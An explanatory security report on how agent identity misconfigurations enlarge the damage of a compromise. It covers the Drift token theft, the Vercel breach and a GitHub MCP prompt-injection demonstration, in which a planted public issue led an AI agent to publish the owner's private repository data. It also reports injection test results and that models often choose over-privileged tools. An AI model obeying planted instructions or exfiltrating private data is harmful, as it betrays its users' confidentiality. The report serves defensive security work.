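# How Identity Misconfiguration Widens the Damage from a Compromised AI Agent

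## What an agent identity is and how its blast radius is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by querying a database, editing a code repository or sending email. Each tool connects to an ordinary business system, which checks the identity behind a request before acting on it. The agent identity is the account or other principal that those systems use to identify the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent, or steals the key that proves its identity, gains all the access that identity has. The damage therefore depends heavily on access settings chosen long before the attack.

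An identity misconfiguration is a setting that gives an identity more access, a longer lifetime or more exposure than its work requires. The blast radius of an identity is all the systems, data and other identities an attacker can harm after compromising it.

Companies have run software under its own accounts for decades, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine to human identities in enterprises at more than 80 to 1. According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), agents differ from older software because they plan and chain actions across systems while no single person approves each step. Official guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is a draft concept paper, and the agency is still collecting comments through its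 project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines the other basic terms for agents. A permission is one authorised operation on one resource, such as reading a particular storage bucket. A grant is the policy decision that confers permissions, and a credential (a password, a key, a token) lets its holder exercise them. Administrators usually assign permissions in named bundles called roles, such as "reader" or "administrator", and a role often includes more permissions than the job needs.

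An agent can act on behalf of a user or under its own account. To delegate access, the user signs in and consents, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another without revealing a password. The agent receives a token whose scopes limit the operations or services it can be used for. A token scoped to reading a calendar cannot be used to send mail, even if the user can send mail. To give an agent its own account, an administrator creates a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, and assigns roles to it directly. The agent can then work when no user is logged in, and its permissions don't depend on those of the person using it.

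Both arrangements can give people unintended access. A healthcare governance professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) described a colleague with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it, which gives everyone who can use the agent access to those records. An attacker who compromises the agent also gains all of its creator's entitlements. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes the service-account version, in which an assistant runs on company-wide credentials and a developer with no right to a repository asks it to fetch the code. Goel suggests using an on-behalf-of token, which limits the agent to the permissions of the user it is serving. This requires extra token management and reduces the agent's independence.

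Many teams cannot tell which of the two arrangements they have, or whether they have both. As a result, according to Microsoft, the logs may show after an incident which tool the agent called, but not who authorised the call or under what role.

### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker who steals an agent's credential can use it from their own computer, and the receiving system will treat the requests as the agent's. This bypasses every safeguard in the agent's software, such as its instructions, content filters and approval prompts. The attacker is then limited only by the controls on the credential and the systems that accept it: the credential's permissions and expiry date, and any check on where requests come from.

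An attacker can also mislead the agent without touching its credential, by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a comment in a code repository. This is usually called prompt injection. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and put it through four scenarios, with ten runs each without defences and ten with light ones. In the undefended runs, the agent acted unsafely 90% of the time when repository files contained injected instructions, and it reached secrets in its own environment every time in the scenario that tested for that. So few runs on one home-made agent are weak evidence of how often this happens in deployed products, but they do show that the attack doesn't require a software bug. The attacker is limited to what the agent can do with its tools while it runs, unless one of those tools can print out a key,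 in which case the attacker can quickly steal the credential as well.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

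Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the person running it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to AI agents. It fits well, because an agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's credentials is in the compiler's position. The agent is probably worse off, since it accepts whole paragraphs of instructions, while the compiler accepted one file name from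 its user.

Control of the issuer, the system that creates credentials, is the most serious of the three. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, model service networks in general, not AI agents specifically, and separate two cases. An attacker who compromises a delegated credential gets the accounts that derive from it, while one who compromises the root of a trust domain can create credentials for every principal in the domain. Reducing an individual agent's permissions does nothing against the second attacker, who can create a credential for another account.

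Splitting services into domains with separate roots does help, although each extra boundary slows the calls that cross it. In a replay with measured network overhead and invented risk figures, Taipale and Lainio found designs with up to six domains that had as much as 36% lower expected impact than a single domain. The benefit disappears if the domains all accept credentials from one shared issuer. Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees cover misled agents but not a compromised identity provider, which their threat model excludes.

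### Ways in, and what follows

All three are ways of getting control, and the attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try. Blast radius concerns what happens after the attacker has control. The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* similarly distinguishes exposure (how easily an attacker can reach an identity) from impact (how much control the attacker would gain from there).

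An agent's attack surface and blast radius vary independently. A help-desk agent that answers anyone on the internet but can read only a public manual has a large attack surface and almost no blast radius. A maintenance agent that only two engineers can start, but that has administrator rights over every database, has a small attack surface and a large blast radius. A better filter for injected text reduces the attack surface but doesn't change the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the point that an agent's blast radius comes from its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them.

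### From effective authority to reach

The permissions on an agent's own account are a poor guide to what it can do. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority at a given moment as every pair of an operation and a resource that the agent can bring about, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Goel describes an agent that has no right to deploy code but can trigger a build pipeline that does. Under this broader definition, deployment is part of that agent's authority.

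An agent's blast radius is hard to measure because a credential issuer can add up only what it has issued. Parkinson and colleagues note that this total leaves out credentials left inside tools, tokens that tool servers have kept, and confused deputies. They treat sound accounting as an open research question.

Blast radius takes the same idea and follows it to the end. Start with a set that contains only the compromised identity. Add everything that identity can get at, including any credentials. Then add whatever each new credential opens, and keep going until a round adds nothing. In symbols, with S₀ as the starting set,

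Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ Opens(Sₖ),

where Opens(S) is everything that the identities and credentials in S give access to. The sets can only grow, and an organisation has finitely many accounts and systems, so the process must stop. The set at which it stops is the blast radius.

Suppose an agent's role lets it read two storage buckets and one stored secret, which is the password of a service account that controls ten databases. The first round adds the two buckets and the secret, the second adds the service account, the third adds the ten databases, and the fourth adds nothing, so the agent reaches twelve data stores. A reviewer who checked only the role would find three read permissions and probably move on. If the agent couldn't read the secret, the process would stop after one round, with only the two buckets. The secret also gives the agent more than read access, because the service account can alter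 or delete the databases.

A plain count treats every store alike. Taipale and Lainio attach a weight w(v) to each service v, for how much its loss would matter, and a probability p(x) to the compromise of each identity x. The impact of one compromise is the total weight of what it reaches, and the score for the whole design is

Σₓ p(x) · Σ w(v), with the inner sum over every v reachable from x.

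Give every store in the example a weight of 1, and give the agent and the service account a 1% chance each of compromise over some period. With the secret in place the score is 0.01 × 12 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.22. Without it, the score is 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.12. So the change that cut the agent's own blast radius by five-sixths cut the organisation's expected loss by a bit less than half, because attackers can still go after the service account by some other route. (The formula counts a database twice if both identities fall, which makes it an upper bound. If the two compromises are independent, the exact figure for the first case is 0.219.)

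*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) measured how far such chains reach in a real organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. The researchers drew a graph with an arrow wherever one machine, account or security group could control another. An attacker who takes over a machine picks up the identities of the people logged in to it, uses their administrator rights to take over more machines, and finds more identities there. The researchers called this an identity snowball. Of 1,000 machines sampled at random, 981 could start a snowball that reached more than 1,000 others.

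Ten rounds of configuration fixes brought the 981 down to 41. The first round cut it to 453 with only 78 changes, which the researchers attributed mainly to withdrawing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. Judging accounts one at a time worked much less well: a rule that ranked accounts by their logins and administrator rights, then confined them to one machine each, left 776. These figures were calculated on a graph from 2007, and a firewall would sometimes have blocked a step that the graph allows, so they are closer to upper bounds than to forecasts. They are still good evidence that direct grants can look harmless in a list but be dangerous in combination. Commercial attack-path scanners now draw similar graphs.

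Delegation between agents raises the same problem in a newer form. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if every agent in a chain passes on a scope no wider than its own, together with a shrinking risk budget, the maximal blast radius can never grow along the chain. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent gets at most the scope and budget at that position. The proof is sound, but its bound covers only the resources that the scope lists. If one of them is a readable password for an account outside the chain, as in the bucket example, the attacker can use that account to exceed the bound, even though no agent passed on a wider scope than its own.

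### How long the access lasts

Reach describes what an attacker could eventually get, but getting it takes time. Dunagan and colleagues measured how quickly their snowball attack would spread under the assumption most favourable to the defender, that each login ticket disappeared as soon as the login ended. Even so, in the median case the attacker held more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. Cutting off the attacker's access on the first afternoon would have protected many of those machines.

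Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring authority-time, the extra authority an agent holds added up over the duration of a task, and lending that authority on priced leases. In the bucket example, an agent that can reach all twelve stores around the clock accumulates 12 × 24 = 288 store-hours a day. If it can access the secret for the ten databases only during the one hour it needs them, the total falls to 2 × 24 + 10 × 1 = 58. This reduction is real only if the password stops working at the end of the hour, because otherwise an attacker who copied it during that hour can still reach all ten databases.

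Access often outlasts its purpose because the system doesn't record when that purpose has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that need a file for one step of a job but keep access to it for the whole job. The paper's prototype withdraws access when the step ends. In a controlled comparison, it refused all ten attempts to reuse expired access, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need the lingering access in those tests.

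Shortening the time an agent has access does not reduce every harm in proportion. Parkinson and colleagues concede that a disclosure can happen in seconds. Revoking a permission also cannot recover data the agent has already read. Time limits help most against an attacker who arrives late, wants to keep reading new data, or needs several days to work through a chain of accounts.

### Least privilege and the ways of missing it

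The usual standard for judging whether a setting is excessive is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They justified the rule primarily as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, on a page that *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints for a security course. The rule suits agents well because an agent holds the same permissions whether it has made a mistake or an attacker is steering it.

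Almost no one limits identities to the permissions they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's study of cloud systems, in which identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Agents do not correct for this on their own. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when one with fewer privileges would have worked.

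*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays an account of a year of internal deployments in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. It recommends a read-only identity by default and a separate, narrower one for approved changes. This helps protect data from damage but does much less to prevent leaks, since anything an agent can read may end up in its output.

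Six misconfigurations account for most of what can go wrong with an agent's identity. The first four closely match risks that OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, lists for non-human identities: overprivileged identities, reuse, long-lived secrets and improper offboarding. The fifth, open invocation, means that anyone, or any account in the organisation, can start the agent. The sixth, unrestricted network origin, means that the agent's credential works from any computer.

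| Misconfiguration | Attack surface | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | Mostly unchanged | Wider |
| Shared credentials | Wider: more places to steal from | Wider: one credential covers every sharer's needs |
| Long-lived secrets | Wider: old copies still work | Same reach, for longer |
| Missing owners | Wider: abandoned accounts stay open | Same reach, for longer |
| Open invocation | Wider | Unchanged for the agent itself |
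| Unrestricted network origin | Wider | Unchanged for the identity itself |

Excess permissions usually build up through small, convenient choices. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reader role because its first task is only to read. Later the agent has to fix what it finds, so the team grants broader access than it meant to and moves on. The "mostly" in the table is there because some extra permissions also expose the agent to text from strangers. For example, an agent given access to a public mailbox can then receive injected instructions through it.

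Sharing one credential among several agents increases the damage in both columns. It also hampers the response, because a defender cannot revoke the credential for the compromised agent without stopping the others. Microsoft warns that sharing makes revocation slow and incomplete. Long-lived secrets are dangerous because a forgotten copy can keep working for years. Aembit's *OWASP's Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that 64% of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026. Secrets often stay valid this long because no named person owns the account. Nobody then has a reason to retire it, and during an incident nobody knows whether switching it off will break something.

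For a single identity, open invocation and unrestricted network origin affect only the attack surface, but once an attacker is inside, they can also widen the blast radius. If any account in the company can start a powerful agent, that agent is part of every account's blast radius. Network origin matters in a similar way for the service account in the bucket example. If its password worked only from one particular server, an attacker who copied it from the compromised agent could not use it from elsewhere, and might be left with access to only the two buckets.

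## Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent, 2025

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. They used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies keep their customer lists and support tickets in Salesforce, and Drift's customers had connected the agent to it. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, held the tokens for all of them.

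Google's threat researchers published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and says that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* give the same dates for the thefts. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms the revocation date and adds that revoking the tokens ended the attackers' access to Salesforce through Drift.

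The usual figure of more than 700 victims is less firm. It comes from what Google's researchers told reporters, and their written advisory gives no count. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* gives Google's estimate as more than 700 organisations "potentially impacted". Larsen later told The Record, for its article *Salesloft*, that Google knew of at least 700 victims. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, omits "potentially" in its *Cybersecurity Alert*. It is safest to read 700 as the number of organisations that may have lost data.

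### How one supplier came to hold so many keys

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which traced the intrusion to 22 March 2025, more than four months before the first known data theft. According to Salesloft, the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June, and in that time they downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and took the customers' OAuth tokens. In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

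Each customer decided separately to connect Drift, usually to its own Salesforce system. But a chat agent has to work when no employee is there to sign in, so Drift kept a token for every customer. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

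Salesforce kept its customers separate from one another, but Drift undid that separation by keeping many customers' tokens in one store. Drift didn't issue the Salesforce tokens, but storing them together had much the same effect as the shared issuer in Taipale and Lainio's model. A customer that reviewed its own settings would have seen one chat integration, with no sign that its token was stored alongside hundreds of others.

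Besides the Salesforce tokens, the attackers took tokens for Drift Email, an integration that reads mailboxes. They used these on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, having confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens, Google told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop.

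### Why the tokens raised no login challenge

Many companies require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. With OAuth, that check happens when an administrator signs in and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, which Drift presents with each request, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The check isn't repeated in these later steps because no person takes part in them.

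Anyone who presented a stolen token therefore looked like Drift. FINRA says the attackers bypassed multi-factor authentication this way. Changing employees' passwords would not have helped much either, since the attackers weren't using them. In a separate campaign, callers persuaded staff to approve a malicious app. The FBI says such an app's activity can look like that of a trusted integration because Salesforce itself issues the tokens.

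Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, gives the most detailed account from a victim. The attackers entered its Salesforce system late on 12 August. Over the next two days they worked out what kinds of records it held, how support staff handled cases and how many requests the system would accept. After a break of nearly 48 hours they returned to count the support cases. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

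The token evidently gave broad access. The attackers used it to list every type of record in the system and to count accounts, contacts and users, although Cloudflare concluded that only support case data was exposed. A website chat agent seems unlikely to need the full text of every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to outside applications and to keep vendors off administrator accounts.

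### Secrets inside the stolen records

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers' main aim was to collect credentials. They saw the attackers search the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Any that still worked would have extended the blast radius to systems with no connection to Drift.

Attackers can find credentials in support tickets because people paste keys and logs into them when something is broken. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for secrets, but it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let software use a Cloudflare account, in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity. The tokens put Cloudflare's customers at risk, some of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

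There is good evidence that the attackers obtained secrets and tried at least one, but much less evidence that they gained access with any of them. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the data contained victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the attackers tested a Cloudflare API token they had obtained elsewhere, possibly from another Drift customer's records. The token was invalid. This doesn't rule out later break-ins with stolen secrets, which would be difficult to trace back to a support ticket.

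### What customers' settings changed

The identity company Okta had also connected Drift to Salesforce and was also a target. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against one of the company's Salesforce systems and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta found the failed attempts in its logs and later matched them to indicators Google had published.

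Cloudflare's Salesforce system, by contrast, accepted the stolen credential from two addresses that were not Drift's, one at the hosting company DigitalOcean and one at AWS. Drift ran on AWS, so a rule that allowed all AWS addresses would have let the second one through. An allowlist therefore has to be limited to the supplier's own addresses, which customers could have obtained. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had declared its address ranges before the attack and that Salesforce lets customers restrict access by address.

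This account comes from Okta, which sells identity products and is describing its own success. Still, the mechanism is simple, and both Cloudflare and the FBI recommend the same restriction. Okta says it took significant effort to apply the restriction to both software connections and people, including putting all employees on a VPN with fixed exit addresses. The VPN was for employees' own logins, so a company that wanted only to protect its Drift token could have done less. According to Okta, many other software providers don't offer the restriction at all.

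An address restriction might also have failed if the attackers had been able to send their requests from Drift's AWS environment, which they had already entered, because those requests might have come from approved addresses. Okta also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so that a copied token is useless on another machine. This protection would fail if the attackers could copy the key along with the token, or use the key on the machine where it was stored. Okta claims only that these controls make attacks harder and give defenders time.

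Another way to protect the Salesforce data was to leave Drift unconnected. *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (Sophos, 2025) says that Sophos, a security company, used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to customer data. Its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025. The attackers were already in Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but the data thefts began four months later.

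SpyCloud, another security company, lost customer-relationship data even though it was no longer a customer of Salesloft and Drift, according to BeyondMachines' *SpyCloud confirms data exposure in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack*. It terminated the token access afterwards. The difference between SpyCloud and Secureworks seems to be that Secureworks had removed the integrations as well as the product.

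The Google Workspace thefts show how a narrow grant limits damage. Larsen and colleagues write that the attackers could reach only the mail accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company. That limit held even though the tokens were valid and Google had not yet noticed the theft.

### Twelve days to revocation

The attackers had twelve days between the first known misuse on 8 August and the revocation on 20 August. The revocation came three days too late to stop the main export of Cloudflare's data. It stopped further theft through the same connection but did not disable the secrets in the exported cases.

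Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke the Salesforce tokens for every customer at once. A customer could also cut off its own connection, as Cloudflare later did by disabling Drift's user account and revoking its client ID and secrets. But customers had no warning. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, three days after the revocation and six days after the export.

Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Customers who read it would have had little reason to search their support tickets for exposed passwords. Reconnecting also placed new tokens in Drift, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft said in August that it saw no continuing malicious activity, and no one has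 reported that the attackers stole the new tokens.

Other credentials took longer to revoke. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after confirming their theft on 28 August, about 19 days after the attackers used them. Some customers had connected Drift to other tools with API keys instead of OAuth, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys themselves, inside each tool. Who could end the access therefore depended on the type of credential, and a company with several Drift integrations might have needed to revoke credentials in several places.

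In a similar theft in June 2026, the response was quicker but still came too late to protect some of the data. Klue, which Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* describes as an AI platform for researching competitors, also held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce systems. Datadog Security Labs saw the first suspicious activity on 11 June. Klue removed Salesforce access the next day and revoked all its customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. By then the attackers had already taken customer records, and extortion emails began to arrive on 16 June. The attackers had got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. Revoking it when the prototype ended would have prevented them from getting in that way.

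### Was it an ordinary supplier breach?

The Drift attack didn't depend on an AI model. The attackers didn't trick the chatbot with planted instructions, and a chat box running fixed scripts with the same connections would have exposed the same records. Salesloft said that its separate AI agents, which research accounts and personalise emails, were unaffected. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software, and replayed them against Salesforce in the same way. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, reports that its controls protected it again. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) treats the theft of long-lived tokens from software suppliers as a general pattern, with no special role for AI.

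The objection is right about how the attackers got in, but it is a weaker reason to set the case aside, because the damage came from access that the chat agent's integrations had brought together. Drift was useful because it could reach customer records, mailboxes and other tools without waiting for an employee, and the attackers stole the tokens that made this possible. A company that gives a newer agent the same sort of connections takes on the same risk, however well the model resists manipulation. The incident doesn't show that AI suppliers lose their tokens more often than other suppliers.

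### When an employee grants the access

In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach involving a token stolen from an AI tool. Unlike the companies that had chosen to use Drift, Vercel had never bought the tool, a consumer product from Context AI that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted. Context AI has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, but Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack began with the compromise of Context AI and led to the employee's Workspace account.

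The attacker used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, and read some customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and keys. The extent of the damage to each customer depended partly on how it had configured these variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value after it is saved. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked this way.

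The relevant control for the employer was its rule on who may approve outside applications. A review of Vercel's suppliers would probably have missed Context AI, because Vercel was not its customer. A Workspace rule requiring an administrator to approve such broad permissions could have stopped the grant, so that no token was issued for an attacker to steal.

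## A coding agent with a broad GitHub token

The attackers in the Drift and Vercel breaches had to steal a token before they could read anything, but a coding agent can leak private data without a stolen token. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a stranger's message in a public repository led the owner's AI agent to publish information from the owner's private repositories. The agent could do this because its GitHub access covered all of them.

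### The Model Context Protocol

The agent reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server sits between the agent and a service and gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name and a description. One tool might read an issue (a bug report or request posted on a repository), and another might open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as which repository to use. The server then sends the request to the service, usually with a credential, and returns the answer to the model as text.

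MCP sets a common format for finding and calling tools, but the credential determines what those calls can do. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could access private data because GitHub's open-source MCP server uses the user's account. GitHub therefore treats the agent's requests as the user's own.

### What happened in the demonstration

The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions for an AI agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to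 South America.

GitHub's access checks worked as designed. The owner had the right to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and GitHub had no way to detect that a stranger's text had prompted the requests. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

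The IP address restriction that protected Okta in the Drift attack would not have helped here, nor would tying the token to a cryptographic key, because the requests came from the owner's own setup. Revoking the token would have required someone to notice the problem first, and the agent published the data while answering a single request.

Parkinson and colleagues explain the leak using what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The danger comes from the combination, so reviewing each tool separately can miss it. In the demonstration, the untrusted content came from the public issue, and the owner's access provided both the private data and the way to send it out.

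Invariant Labs staged the attack on demo repositories, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Newer models also resist planted instructions much better than Claude 4 Opus did. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three newer Claude models when an automated check on the agent's actions was running. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding tool.

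Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against a current one might do better. Even so, the results are good evidence that the attack surface has shrunk since May 2025, but a successful attack could still do as much damage as it could then.

### Counting what the token allows

GitHub users can create two types of personal access token. A classic token has scopes that specify which types of operation it allows, and its "repo" scope applies to every repository the user can access. A fine-grained token can be limited to chosen repositories and chosen operations, such as reading.

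Parkinson and colleagues found that a classic token with the repo scope lets an agent using the August 2026 version of GitHub's server run about 40 tools in every repository the user can access. Of these tools, 16 can write. To summarise the open issues of one repository, an agent needs two read-only tools on that repository.

Suppose a developer has 30 repositories, one public and 29 private. The number of tool and repository pairs open to the agent is about

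40 × 30 = 1,200,

and 16 × 30 = 480 of those can change something. The task needs 2 × 1 = 2 pairs, and neither of them writes. So the agent holds roughly 600 times the access it needs. The figure of 1,200 is a slight overcount, because some tools don't act on a particular repository. It also depends on how much the developer owns. Parkinson and colleagues' own worked example has 50 repositories, which would give 2,000 pairs for the same two-tool task.

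This ratio shows how far the token is from least privilege, but it is a poor measure of danger. The leak required only a few pairs: reading issues on the public repository, reading private repositories, and opening a pull request on the public one. An administrator could remove a thousand other pairs and the leak would still be possible. The danger depends more on whether one token can both read private repositories and write to public ones, as the table shows for this developer.

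| Token | Pairs, at most | Can read private repositories | Can publish on the public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, repo scope | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only, all 30 repositories | 720 | Yes | No |
| Read and write, public repository only | 40 | No | Yes |
| Read-only, public repository only | 24 | No | No |

Parkinson and colleagues point out that the read-only token for the public repository would have prevented the attack. The agent would still have read the planted issue and might have tried to obey it, but GitHub would have blocked both the private read and the pull request. A read-only token for all 30 repositories gives weaker protection, because it blocks the pull request but still lets the agent load private data and send it out through another tool, such as email. With read and write access to only the public repository, a misled agent could damage the public code but would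 have no private code to publish.

Even the narrowest of these tokens allows up to 24 tools, but the task needs only two. In December, GitHub (2025) added a setting that lets users load individual tools instead of whole groups, so the agent can start with only the two it needs. This setting doesn't change what the token allows, so it would not limit someone who copied the token.

### Why the next task widens the token

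In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. With a narrow token, the user has to stop each time to edit it or create a new one. It is easy to see why people choose a broad token, which avoids this daily inconvenience and may never cause visible harm.

Giving the token write access to the public repository is enough to fix the build there and exposes nothing private. If the user also adds a private repository to the same token, an agent compromised by prompt injection can copy private data into the public repository, even if the token covers only those two repositories.

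Using separate tokens would keep public and private work apart, as long as the agent never holds both tokens in one session. Invariant Labs similarly recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, such as copying a fix from a private project to a public one. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose granting the extra access for one task and then withdrawing it.

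GitHub has changed its server several times since the demonstration, and the changes help to different degrees:

- In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as keys and tokens. This would not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad.
- The December release added an optional "lockdown mode", which restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. It could have kept the planted issue away from the agent, but a maintainer who wants a summary of strangers' bug reports needs the agent to read them.
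- In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server now hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit. A token with the repo scope still reaches every repository, so this does little for the developer in the example.

The January announcement also describes how the server uses OAuth to request further scopes only when a task needs them. This makes it easier to start with little access, but each request is one more thing for the user to approve.

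### How well approval prompts work

By default, users must confirm each tool call in Claude Desktop, so an attentive owner could have stopped the demonstration when the agent tried to read a private repository or open a pull request. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gave no figures. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this claim as the researchers' suspicion.

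Better evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure Parkinson and colleagues cite. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic tested more directly whether people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get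 tired of reading them.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts in its product with an automated check. But the effect is large enough that even if developers protecting their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

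People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Choosing which repositories an agent can use is more like judging a plan than a single command, so users might choose more carefully, though Anthropic didn't test this.

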